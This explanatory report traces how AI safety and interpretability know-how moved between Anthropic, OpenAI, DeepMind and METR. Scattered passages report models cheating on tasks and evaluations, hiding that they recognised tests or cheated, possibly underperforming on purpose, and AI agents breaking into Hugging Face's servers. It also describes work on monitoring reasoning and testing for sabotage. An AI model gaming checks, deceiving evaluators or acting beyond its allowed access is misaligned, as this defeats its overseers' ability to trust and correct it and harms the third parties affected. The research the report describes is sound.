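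In October 2023 Anthropic reported extracting thousands of features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, including features for DNA sequences and legal language. The following May it did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified that feature, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. In 2025 they traced how features influence each other while a model answers a single question. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas as an intermediate step toward answering "Austin".

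Olah worked in much the same way at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. His teams made pictures or interactive displays of what each part of a network responds to, and they studied something small, such as one family of neurons or a two-layer model, at length before trying anything larger. They also wrote long explanatory articles for the web instead of short conference papers. At Google and OpenAI these appeared in *Distill*, an online journal Olah helped start, and Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread looks much like it.

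Anthropic also publishes findings too minor for a paper. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) asked readers to treat such results as they would a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Publishing them gives outsiders some of what Collins's laser builders could learn only by visiting or telephoning.

### The same method at four organisations

Hoagy Cunningham, Lee Sharkey and three colleagues, none of them at a frontier lab, posted work on sparse autoencoders for language models a few weeks before Anthropic published a similar method. Sharkey and two others had posted preliminary results in December 2022. DeepMind followed in April 2024 and OpenAI that June.

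| Published | Group | Model studied | Link with Olah |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia, up to 410 million parameters | had read his team's articles |
| October 2023 | Anthropic | one-layer model | he helped lead the work |
| April 2024 | Google DeepMind | models of up to 7 billion parameters | Nanda, a former colleague |
| May 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | he helped lead the work |
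| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | one author of *Zoom In*, Gabriel Goh |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 | Nanda, a former colleague |

Cunningham's group provides a comparison that the RLHF case mostly lacked, because it did its work without a recruit from Anthropic or OpenAI. It could draw on a long article on superposition that Anthropic published in 2022, which suggested this kind of solution, and on related mathematics that neuroscientists had used since the 1990s. But it had no large model to study, because the weights of Claude and GPT-4, unlike Pythia's, are not public. Outside institutions may find it harder to get access to the inside of a frontier model than to acquire the know-how to study it.

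Cunningham later joined Anthropic. Someone who looked only at his work there might think Anthropic taught him a method he had already helped develop elsewhere. Singh and Agrawal found something similar in patents, where firms were using recruits' ideas before hiring them.

### Anthropic, which hired the founder

The articles that Olah had published at OpenAI were free to read, so Anthropic could have learned the basic approach without him. As with RLHF, Anthropic had no earlier record to compare with its later work. Olah probably added the conviction that the work was worth doing. In 2020 many researchers doubted that neurons had clear meanings, and Olah's team had spent thousands of hours studying them before it felt confident that most did. The Glasgow physicists learned similar patience from Checkhov, and reading about it in a paper may not persuade other researchers to put in the same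 hours.

There is good evidence that Olah's colleagues learned from him. Of the two dozen or so people who wrote Anthropic's 2021 paper, he was the only one who had also worked on *Zoom In*. Joshua Batson, who came to lead the work on circuits, was trained in pure mathematics and had worked on genomics and microscopy, according to the introduction to Batson's talk *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. By 2026 Anthropic was publishing major interpretability papers without Olah as an author. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for putting activations into words.

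However, Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing, who helped write that paper, had done interpretability research at OpenAI, so it is not a clean test of learning by hiring. Anthropic kept recruiting people who already knew the field.

### OpenAI, which lost him

OpenAI kept the articles, the software and some of the researchers, including Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, who had co-written *Zoom In*. In 2023 Cammarata started a project that used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. The results were poor, with fewer than 2% of the neurons interpretable even on a generous measure, but the project shows that the group was working on problems of its own.

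A year later Leo Gao, Wu and their colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. They replaced the penalty on feature strengths with a simpler rule that keeps only the strongest few features and sets the rest to zero. They also addressed the common problem of "dead" features, which stop activating on any text and waste computing power. Only 7% of the features in OpenAI's largest autoencoder were dead, compared with about 65% in the largest one Anthropic had reported two weeks earlier. The two labs studied different models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but OpenAI was clearly not behind Anthropic on this problem after Olah left.

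So a lab can rebuild after a founder leaves. OpenAI took about three and a half years to publish work of this standard on its leading model, but it is unclear how much of that delay came from missing know-how. The company may have given interpretability a low priority for a while, and the method did not exist when Olah left. Goh was also one of the authors, so OpenAI never had to start with only newcomers.

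OpenAI then lost more interpretability researchers. Wu was at Anthropic by January 2025, when *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) listed him as a co-author. Mossing later joined Anthropic too, and Cammarata went to Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. OpenAI continued its interpretability work. In 2025 it used sparse autoencoders to find features behind a model's tendency to misbehave after training on bad advice, and Gao's group trained small models with most of their weights set to zero, which made the circuits easier to read.

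OpenAI has since sought more outside help. After its models caused security breaches in the summer of 2026, its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess the company's models on site. OpenAI may therefore benefit somewhat from the know-how of Cammarata, a former employee, without rehiring him.

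### Google DeepMind, which hired a colleague

DeepMind had an interpretability team before Nanda arrived, so he joined people who were already interested in the subject, as Irving had with RLHF. In January 2023, DeepMind researchers published Tracr, which converts a simple program into the weights of a small language model so that others can test their interpretability tools on a network whose workings they already know. Nanda was not an author, but János Kramár was, and he was still working with the team under Nanda in 2025.

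Under Nanda, the team turned heavily to sparse autoencoders. In July 2024 it released more than 400 of them for Gemma 2, an open Google model. Colleagues such as Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Tom Lieberum led much of this work, which suggests that it did not depend on Nanda's own labour. Nanda probably influenced the change of direction, but OpenAI made a similar change without hiring anyone from Anthropic, so DeepMind might well have made it without him.

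Anthropic in turn used a technique from Rajamanoharan's group in its 2025 work on tracing circuits. The group had found that autoencoders reconstruct activations better if each feature counts as zero until it passes its own threshold. Anthropic needed only the group's paper to adopt the technique.

Nanda's work is a small example of what an employee can lawfully take from a lab. At Anthropic, he had used Garcon, an internal tool for inspecting and changing a model's activations. After leaving, he wrote TransformerLens, a free program whose design he says owes a great deal to Garcon. He could not take the code, but he knew what a good tool felt like to use, and Anthropic had also published a description of Garcon. Anyone could download TransformerLens, so it benefited others besides his new employer.

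Such tools helped many people learn without joining a lab. Nanda has mentored about 50 researchers through the training programme MATS, according to its profile *Neel Nanda*. Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* describes the public notebook and interactive website that came with Anthropic's circuit-tracing method. The interviewer Robert Wiblin estimates that the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years, far more than Olah could have trained in person. This growth is evidence that hiring from a lab is unnecessary, but practice with somebody experienced may still be valuable, since mentoring also involves personal contact.

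### Less ambition at DeepMind and Anthropic

The original hope was to understand a network completely, perhaps well enough to show that it was not deceiving anyone. DeepMind's team dropped this as its main aim in 2025. Lewis Smith, Nanda and six colleagues announced the change that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Nanda explained how his team's results had led to it in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

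In the first half of 2024, Nanda's team tried to improve its sparse autoencoders' scores, and Nanda thinks it learned little. The team then tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. They were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, much simpler tools did better. One of these, a steering vector, is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts. Anthropic used one to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising that it was being tested, because this recognition was spoiling the tests. Nanda's team now allows about two weeks for open-ended exploration before it looks for a concrete task that would show whether the findings are useful.

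Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He gave two pressing reasons. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

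In the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which that model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

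Interpretability methods that describe a model's internal activity in sentences may change which know-how an institution needs. The results of sparse autoencoders take training to interpret, whereas anybody can read a sentence. But the method's training does not directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent one may be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. Knowing when to make such a check is the sort of skill newcomers lack.

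### Whether former colleagues think alike

Researchers who move between labs bring both their skills and their opinions about what is worth studying. If those opinions are wrong, several labs may waste years on the same research, and outsiders may mistake the labs' agreement for independent confirmation.

Superposition could be such a case. It was the main reason for building sparse autoencoders, on which Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all spent heavily. In the autumn of 2026 Cammarata, who had found the original example with Olah in 2019, argued that they had misread it. In the example, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, apparently to be stored there for later use. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, and that Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of the same kind.

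Cammarata attributes most of the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's neurons to flaws in the model's design. In a better-designed model of the same size, trained on the same data, he found that at least 99% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had once found almost none in the original's last layer. In a preliminary check of a modern language model, roughly 90% of neurons had one main function, though he warns that the figure depends on what counts as one function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained tools but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

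These results are a few weeks old, and Goodfire has a business interest in them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the labs can tell whether they hold for models whose designs are secret. Anthropic also had evidence for superposition from small artificial networks. But if Cammarata is right, misreading a single circuit helped divert the whole field, and one of the people who had misread it noticed the mistake seven years later.

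Job moves are not the only cause of this. Cunningham's group accepted superposition too, though its members had only read about it. Outsiders who learned the method from persuasive articles also picked up its assumptions, so an institution that trains its own staff from the literature would not avoid them.

The linked labs also disagree on some things. DeepMind and Anthropic both moved away from seeking a complete understanding of models, but they seem to have been responding to the same events more than following a shared school of thought. Nanda stressed disappointing experiments, and Lindsey stressed models that hide their reasoning and misbehave. Gao, at OpenAI, publicly defended that ambitious goal in the same month that DeepMind's team abandoned it, and Cammarata now thinks its prospects are better than he had feared.

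Hiring can also bring disagreement into a lab. In 2024 Josh Engels, then at MIT, and colleagues showed that some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which does not fit the simple view that each feature is a single direction. DeepMind later hired him. A new institution that wants a second opinion on a lab's interpretability results should look for someone like Engels who knows the methods well and has already found something wrong with them.

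## OpenAI's Superalignment team after 2024

OpenAI recovered over several years from losing Chris Olah, and some of his collaborators stayed during that time. It faced a harder challenge in 2024, when both leaders of its Superalignment team and several of the team's main researchers left within a few months. Most of those whose next employer is known went to Anthropic.

### The plan and its main result

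OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline and promised the team 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then give it large amounts of computing power to work on the rest of the problem. OpenAI also promised to share the results widely and to help make other companies' models safe.

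RLHF works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, and nobody can reliably check a million lines of complicated code. The team studied this problem by letting a small model stand in for the human supervisor. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which showed the best it could do. They scored the result as

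performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, the large model trained on its labels gets 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 90%. Training on the small model's labels has then recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. The team calls it weak-to-strong generalisation when the large model does better than the small model that supervised it.

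Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that GPT-4, supervised by a model about as capable as GPT-2, a 2019 model, typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions. The results were much worse for reward models, which RLHF depends on. The experiment may also have been too easy, because GPT-4 had read a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well. A superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from.

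### The break-up in May 2024

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike's last day was 16 May. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other parts of the company.

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Half a dozen anonymous sources said that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for more (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI had never told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Five of the sources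 said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, while another said the team had been short from the start.

Other researchers who left were more polite. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. John Schulman, a co-founder who left that August, said he wanted to return to hands-on alignment research and that lack of support was not his reason for leaving, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024). Friendly farewells are weak evidence of what they thought, though, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back shares from former staff who criticised it. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the agreements.

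Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company would emphasize testing the models it was developing over theories about controlling future ones. So the two sides disagreed about which safety research was worth doing, as well as how much computing power it should get.

The shortage of computing power at OpenAI makes it harder to judge what know-how Leike took to Anthropic. If his research went better there, the extra computing power may have helped more than anything he taught his new colleagues.

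### Where the team went

The table includes three researchers who co-wrote the 2023 paper and stayed at OpenAI, to show what the company kept. The dates for Leike, Sutskever and Schulman come from their announcements. MeriTalk reported Burns's start date from his LinkedIn profile.

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Move | Safety work afterwards | Old programme continued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | co-led the team | announced move to Anthropic on 28 May 2024 | leads research on supervising stronger models | yes |
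| Ilya Sutskever | co-led the team | announced his start-up, Safe Superintelligence, on 19 June 2024 | apparently nothing technical published | unknown |
| John Schulman | head of alignment science | announced move to Anthropic on 5 August 2024; at Mira Murati's start-up by February 2025 | studied whether models' written reasoning is honest | partly, at Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | first author of the 2023 paper | left by August 2024; at Anthropic from December 2024 | trained models without human labels | yes |
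| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | co-author | left by August 2024; later at Anthropic | automated alignment research | yes |
| Jeff Wu | co-author | left by August 2024; at Anthropic by January 2025 | interpretability | partly |
| Bowen Baker | co-author | stayed | monitoring models' reasoning | partly |
| Leo Gao | co-author | stayed | interpretability | partly |
| Manas Joglekar | co-author | stayed | training models to follow safety rules and admit mistakes | partly |

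Fortune (2024) reported that Leike was joining Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission", in his words. His new team would work on weak-to-strong generalisation, automated alignment research and scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise work too difficult for them to check unaided. Like Irving and Nanda at DeepMind, he joined people who already cared about the subject. Anthropic had published research on scalable oversight in 2022, and Data Phoenix reported that it expected its existing researchers in that field to report to him.

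In 2025 Leike and Burns helped write a paper on training a model on labels it had generated itself, chosen to be consistent with one another. In April 2026, Anthropic tried something close to the automated researcher that OpenAI had proposed in 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored their attempts. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap on a set of chat answers. The copies of Claude recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

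The result was less useful than it appears from those numbers. One of the best methods produced no clear improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the system it uses to train commercial models. Some copies also cheated. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor.

Leike and Kirchner were co-authors, but the two lead authors, Jiaxin Wen and Liang Qiu, had not worked on the OpenAI paper. This looks like learning by hiring, though OpenAI had published the code for its 2023 experiments, so Wen and Qiu could have learned much of the method without Leike. The supervisor and student in their experiments were small open models that a university could run.

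Other researchers took up the method from the literature. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, a student will beat its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. It also warned that a student trained for too long starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes. A new institution could therefore train its own staff in the basic method, but it would need a lab's cooperation to find out whether a method fails on a commercial model.

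Using copies of Claude as researchers may also make some know-how less important. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. It would then be harder to design tests that automated researchers cannot cheat on, and to check their results, than to come up with ideas. Weak-to-strong generalisation suits automation unusually well because a single score measures success, so it is too early to assume that the same applies to alignment research in general.

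Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that Schulman had left Anthropic after about six months to join Murati's company. That spring Anthropic published a study he had co-written, which found that models often use a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. As with Askell and the InstructGPT paper, someone going by the publication date alone would link the work to the wrong employer.

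### What OpenAI lost and rebuilt

Goldman reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. He said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

Their later work suggests that OpenAI kept a good deal of know-how. In March 2025 Baker, Gao and colleagues reported using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a more capable model and catch it cheating on programming tasks. This put into practice the team's central idea of having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They also found that penalising the stronger model for thinking about cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it. Joglekar worked on "deliberative alignment", a method published in December 2024 that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A year later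 he and his colleagues trained models to report when they had broken their instructions.

The long-range programme seems to have suffered more. OpenAI has published little on weak-to-strong generalisation itself since 2023, and most of its later alignment work concerns models it has released or will soon release. Altman and Brockman described this approach, so the change may reflect a decision about priorities more than a shortage of people who could do the earlier work.

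OpenAI's safety researchers also lost influence. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments about computing power. A new recruit may know the research as well as Sutskever did and still be unable to get the computing power it requires.

Disbanding the team may have spread its know-how within OpenAI, since people who move to product teams can teach new colleagues. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) notes that Google and Meta had also scattered safety staff and that all three companies defended doing so, while critics thought a dedicated team was more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. Scattering people also separates them from colleagues they relied on, and Palomeras and Melero's study of IBM suggests that some of what they know may be of little use without those colleagues.

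OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in February 2026, when it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, a group of six or seven people whose job was to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. Because the team did little technical research, OpenAI probably lost less safety know-how than the team's name suggests.

The July changes affected many more technical staff. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left as OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain temporarily took over Heidecke's job. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) counts the change as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

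Putting safety and research under one person could bring safety staff into decisions about a model earlier. It could also leave nobody senior whose only job is to argue for safety. Superalignment's history suggests that closeness to research is not enough, since the company's chief scientist led the team and it was still short of computing power.

Glaese brought know-how to OpenAI from DeepMind, where she was first author of the Sparrow paper. In February 2026 OpenAI also hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, who plans for the most severe risks from its models. So OpenAI can still recruit senior safety people from its rivals, although two leaders do not replace a whole team.

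### Gathering safety researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic has continued to attract safety staff from elsewhere. Before he started there, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), in which he set out his doubts and explained why he was leaving a foundation that funds AI safety work to help write the document describing how Claude should behave.

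Carlsmith thought this work suited his skills and would become more important as models grew more capable. A frontier company can also do things that outsiders cannot, such as study its newest models and publish evidence that they are dangerous. He had written about AI risk for years from a distance and expected to learn a lot from seeing development up close. He also saw some benefit in having many colleagues who shared his concerns.

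But Carlsmith worried that Anthropic was taking too many of the field's people. He thought they might come to think alike or hesitate to criticise the company, that some would be more useful elsewhere, and that problems at Anthropic would affect much of the field. He accepted that he was adding to this concentration, that owning Anthropic shares could bias him, and that his presence might make people trust the company too much. He negotiated the right to write freely about AI, but Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there.

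Carlsmith came from a foundation, so his move took nobody away from a rival lab. Leike's did, and whether such a move makes the world safer depends on what the researcher could have achieved by staying. Suppose two labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 19%.

Suppose a researcher's move cuts the risk at the new lab to 9% but raises it at the old one to 12%. The combined risk rises to 1 − 0.91 × 0.88, or about 20%. If the old lab was ignoring the researcher, its risk stays at 10% and the combined risk falls to about 18%.

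Leike could reasonably have believed he was in the second situation, given how often OpenAI refused his team's requests. But the colleagues he left behind went on to do useful research, and they might have done more if he had stayed to argue for them.

When researchers move, publishing their work reduces the harm to other labs, because OpenAI can read what its former staff write at Anthropic. Publishing helps less when a lab has few people who can apply the research. By Mentat's rough count, xAI had hardly any safety staff, so one more experienced researcher would probably make the most difference there, if the company gave that person computing power and followed their advice.

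Carlsmith urged safety researchers to consider non-profits and governments as well as other companies before choosing Anthropic. Those organisations can test models from several labs, so a researcher who joins one may help reduce risk at more than one company. They also need people willing to criticise Anthropic, who become harder to find as more of the field works there or has friends who do.

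## METR and the OpenAI researchers dismissed in October 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is one option for safety researchers who take Carlsmith's advice to look beyond the companies. It focuses on the harm that advanced models could do by working unsupervised for long periods. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR can learn a lab's know-how by hiring its former employees or working with its current ones. In the autumn of 2026, METR recruited a researcher from Anthropic, and OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had been its technical contact for METR.

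### How METR began

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, worked on alignment at OpenAI until 2022. According to an encyclopedia entry hosted by PrivacyTools, she then set up an evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit of Paul Christiano, who had led early RLHF work at OpenAI. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, her team tested whether early versions could copy themselves to new computers and acquire money to keep running, and found that they could not. But the testers never had the final version and could not train the model further, so a better-equipped team might have got it to do more.

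ARC Evals, as the team called itself, then announced that it would leave ARC, and in December 2023 it became METR.

By 2022, hardly anyone had published on how to test an AI agent for dangerous independence. Barnes's team seems to have worked out much of the method itself after she left OpenAI. She probably brought experience with large models and acquaintances at OpenAI, which was willing to give outsiders access to an unreleased model.

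Barnes's colleagues have clearly learned the work. Megan Kinniment led the team's first long report, in 2023, which tried four simple agents on 12 tasks and found they could complete only the easiest. Thomas Kwa and Ben West led METR's best-known study, in 2025, on the length of tasks AI can complete. Barnes was one of many co-authors on both. Most of the newer staff did not come from the labs either. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions software contractors who became employees and researchers hired straight from leading PhD programmes.

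### What a tester has to know

Giving a model a task and seeing whether it succeeds sounds simple. METR's "time horizon", the measure that Kwa and West introduced, shows how much judgement goes into the result. METR times skilled people on tasks of different lengths, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

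where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*.

Suppose β is 1 and a model passes half of a set of eight-hour tasks, so its time horizon appears to be eight hours. Records of the successful runs then show that the model cheated in two out of every five, for example by finding the answer file. The true success rate is 30%, and solving 0.3 = 1 / (1 + 8/h) gives a horizon of 3.4 hours.

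METR found that agents had cheated in some of their apparently successful runs on long tasks. A tester who looks only at the scores will miss the cheating, like an engineer who watches a reward model's score climb without reading the answers.

Testers can also underestimate what a model can do. A model may fail because the program that lets it run commands crashed, because it ran out of time, or because it refused a task it could have done. In its guidance on elicitation (getting a model's best performance), METR calls these spurious failures and tells testers to fix them before drawing conclusions. A newcomer can learn the familiar kinds from the guidance, but recognising a new one takes practice. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR treated the expertise needed for good elicitation as an open question. The answer would help determine whether METR should carry out audits itself or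 design tests for governments and other auditors to run.

A model may also do badly on tests on purpose. Barnes told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that hidden reasoning made this harder to rule out. A model could work out in its reasoning that it is being tested and decide to play down its abilities, and testers who see only its answer would not know. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's full reasoning, under a confidentiality agreement and with OpenAI's lawyers reviewing the report. Testers could not have checked this reasoning without OpenAI's permission, however skilled they were.

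METR has put some of its know-how into software. It has released Hawk, its program for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. Other parts of its know-how are getting harder to automate. Agents can now complete some projects that would take people weeks, and METR has added open-ended challenges, such as working out how to mimic sunlight, for which a simple pass mark is not very informative.

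### Departures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 and wrote two weeks later that he would soon join METR. He gave his reasons in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), and they had little to do with passing on skills. He thought competition pushed every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck. He also doubted there would be enough political will to restrain AI development while outsiders could not see what was happening inside the companies. He wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

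International Business Times reported in *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) that Josh Engels had also left DeepMind for independent safety research. DeepMind had hired Engels, an interpretability researcher, after his work on how models represent days of the week.

METR could read Benton's published work without hiring him, including a 2024 Anthropic paper on testing models for sabotage, of which he was first author. The paper included tests of whether a model could hide its abilities. Benton can add a sense of which results to distrust and how such tests go wrong inside a company. Trade-secret law and his duty of confidentiality bar him from sharing Anthropic's unpublished results, its private test questions or details of its unreleased models. Engels faces the same limits on sharing DeepMind's secrets.

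Benton may be most useful to METR for knowing what to ask. Visitors to the laser laboratories got answers only to the questions they thought of. Someone who has worked on a lab's safety team knows what kinds of records it keeps, so METR can request them and the lab can decide whether to share them. If the existence of a record is itself confidential, though, it is unclear whether Benton could help METR request it.

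Benton's effect on METR's work will be hard to measure. METR staff began a long assessment inside Anthropic two weeks before he left the company, so if METR's work on Anthropic improves, the cause could be that access, his hiring, or both.

METR can compete for such people up to a point. On its careers page, it offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but as a non-profit it has no shares to give. Its hiring process may include an in-person work trial, which is a sensible way to judge tacit knowledge, since a candidate's papers can't show how well they spot a flawed test.

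### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. Their time added up to roughly 27 weeks of one person's work, whereas passing on the sapphire measurement took three visits of a week each. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the project.

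METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It allowed METR to disclose the redactions and describe some of the missing evidence in general terms.

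By contrast, for an earlier, lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but redacted nothing, probably because the reviewers had seen much less. An evaluator with more access to a lab learns more but may be able to share a smaller proportion of it.

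Even METR's own staff may not learn what their colleagues saw. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they call by a codename. These rules guard against leaks, but they also make it harder for one expert's knowledge to spread through the organisation, a process Singh and Agrawal found slow even in ordinary firms. General skills are easier to share. Someone who has spent 11 weeks learning to interpret a lab's internal data can teach colleagues how to approach such data without revealing any of it.

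Labs have some reason to insist on secrecy. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Song and colleagues similarly argued that firms need knowledge of their own to use what a newcomer brings.

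Critics doubt that visiting researchers can act as a check on the lab that hosts them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company could not withdraw. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Such ties helped laser builders arrange visits, but those builders did not have to judge their friends. METR relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, which can address financial ties more easily than friendships.

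### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI asked METR to investigate. METR published its findings in late August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed them both, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

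OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). After the researchers published a letter on 8 October, the company replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the July incident.

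The researchers' explanations come from their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and from posts quoted by ABC News and by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

| Researcher | Earlier employer | Work at OpenAI | Researcher's explanation of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic | monitoring models' written reasoning; contact with METR | OpenAI told him orally that it was because of how he communicated with METR |
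| Jasmine Wang | UK AISI, where she led a team | co-led work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email |
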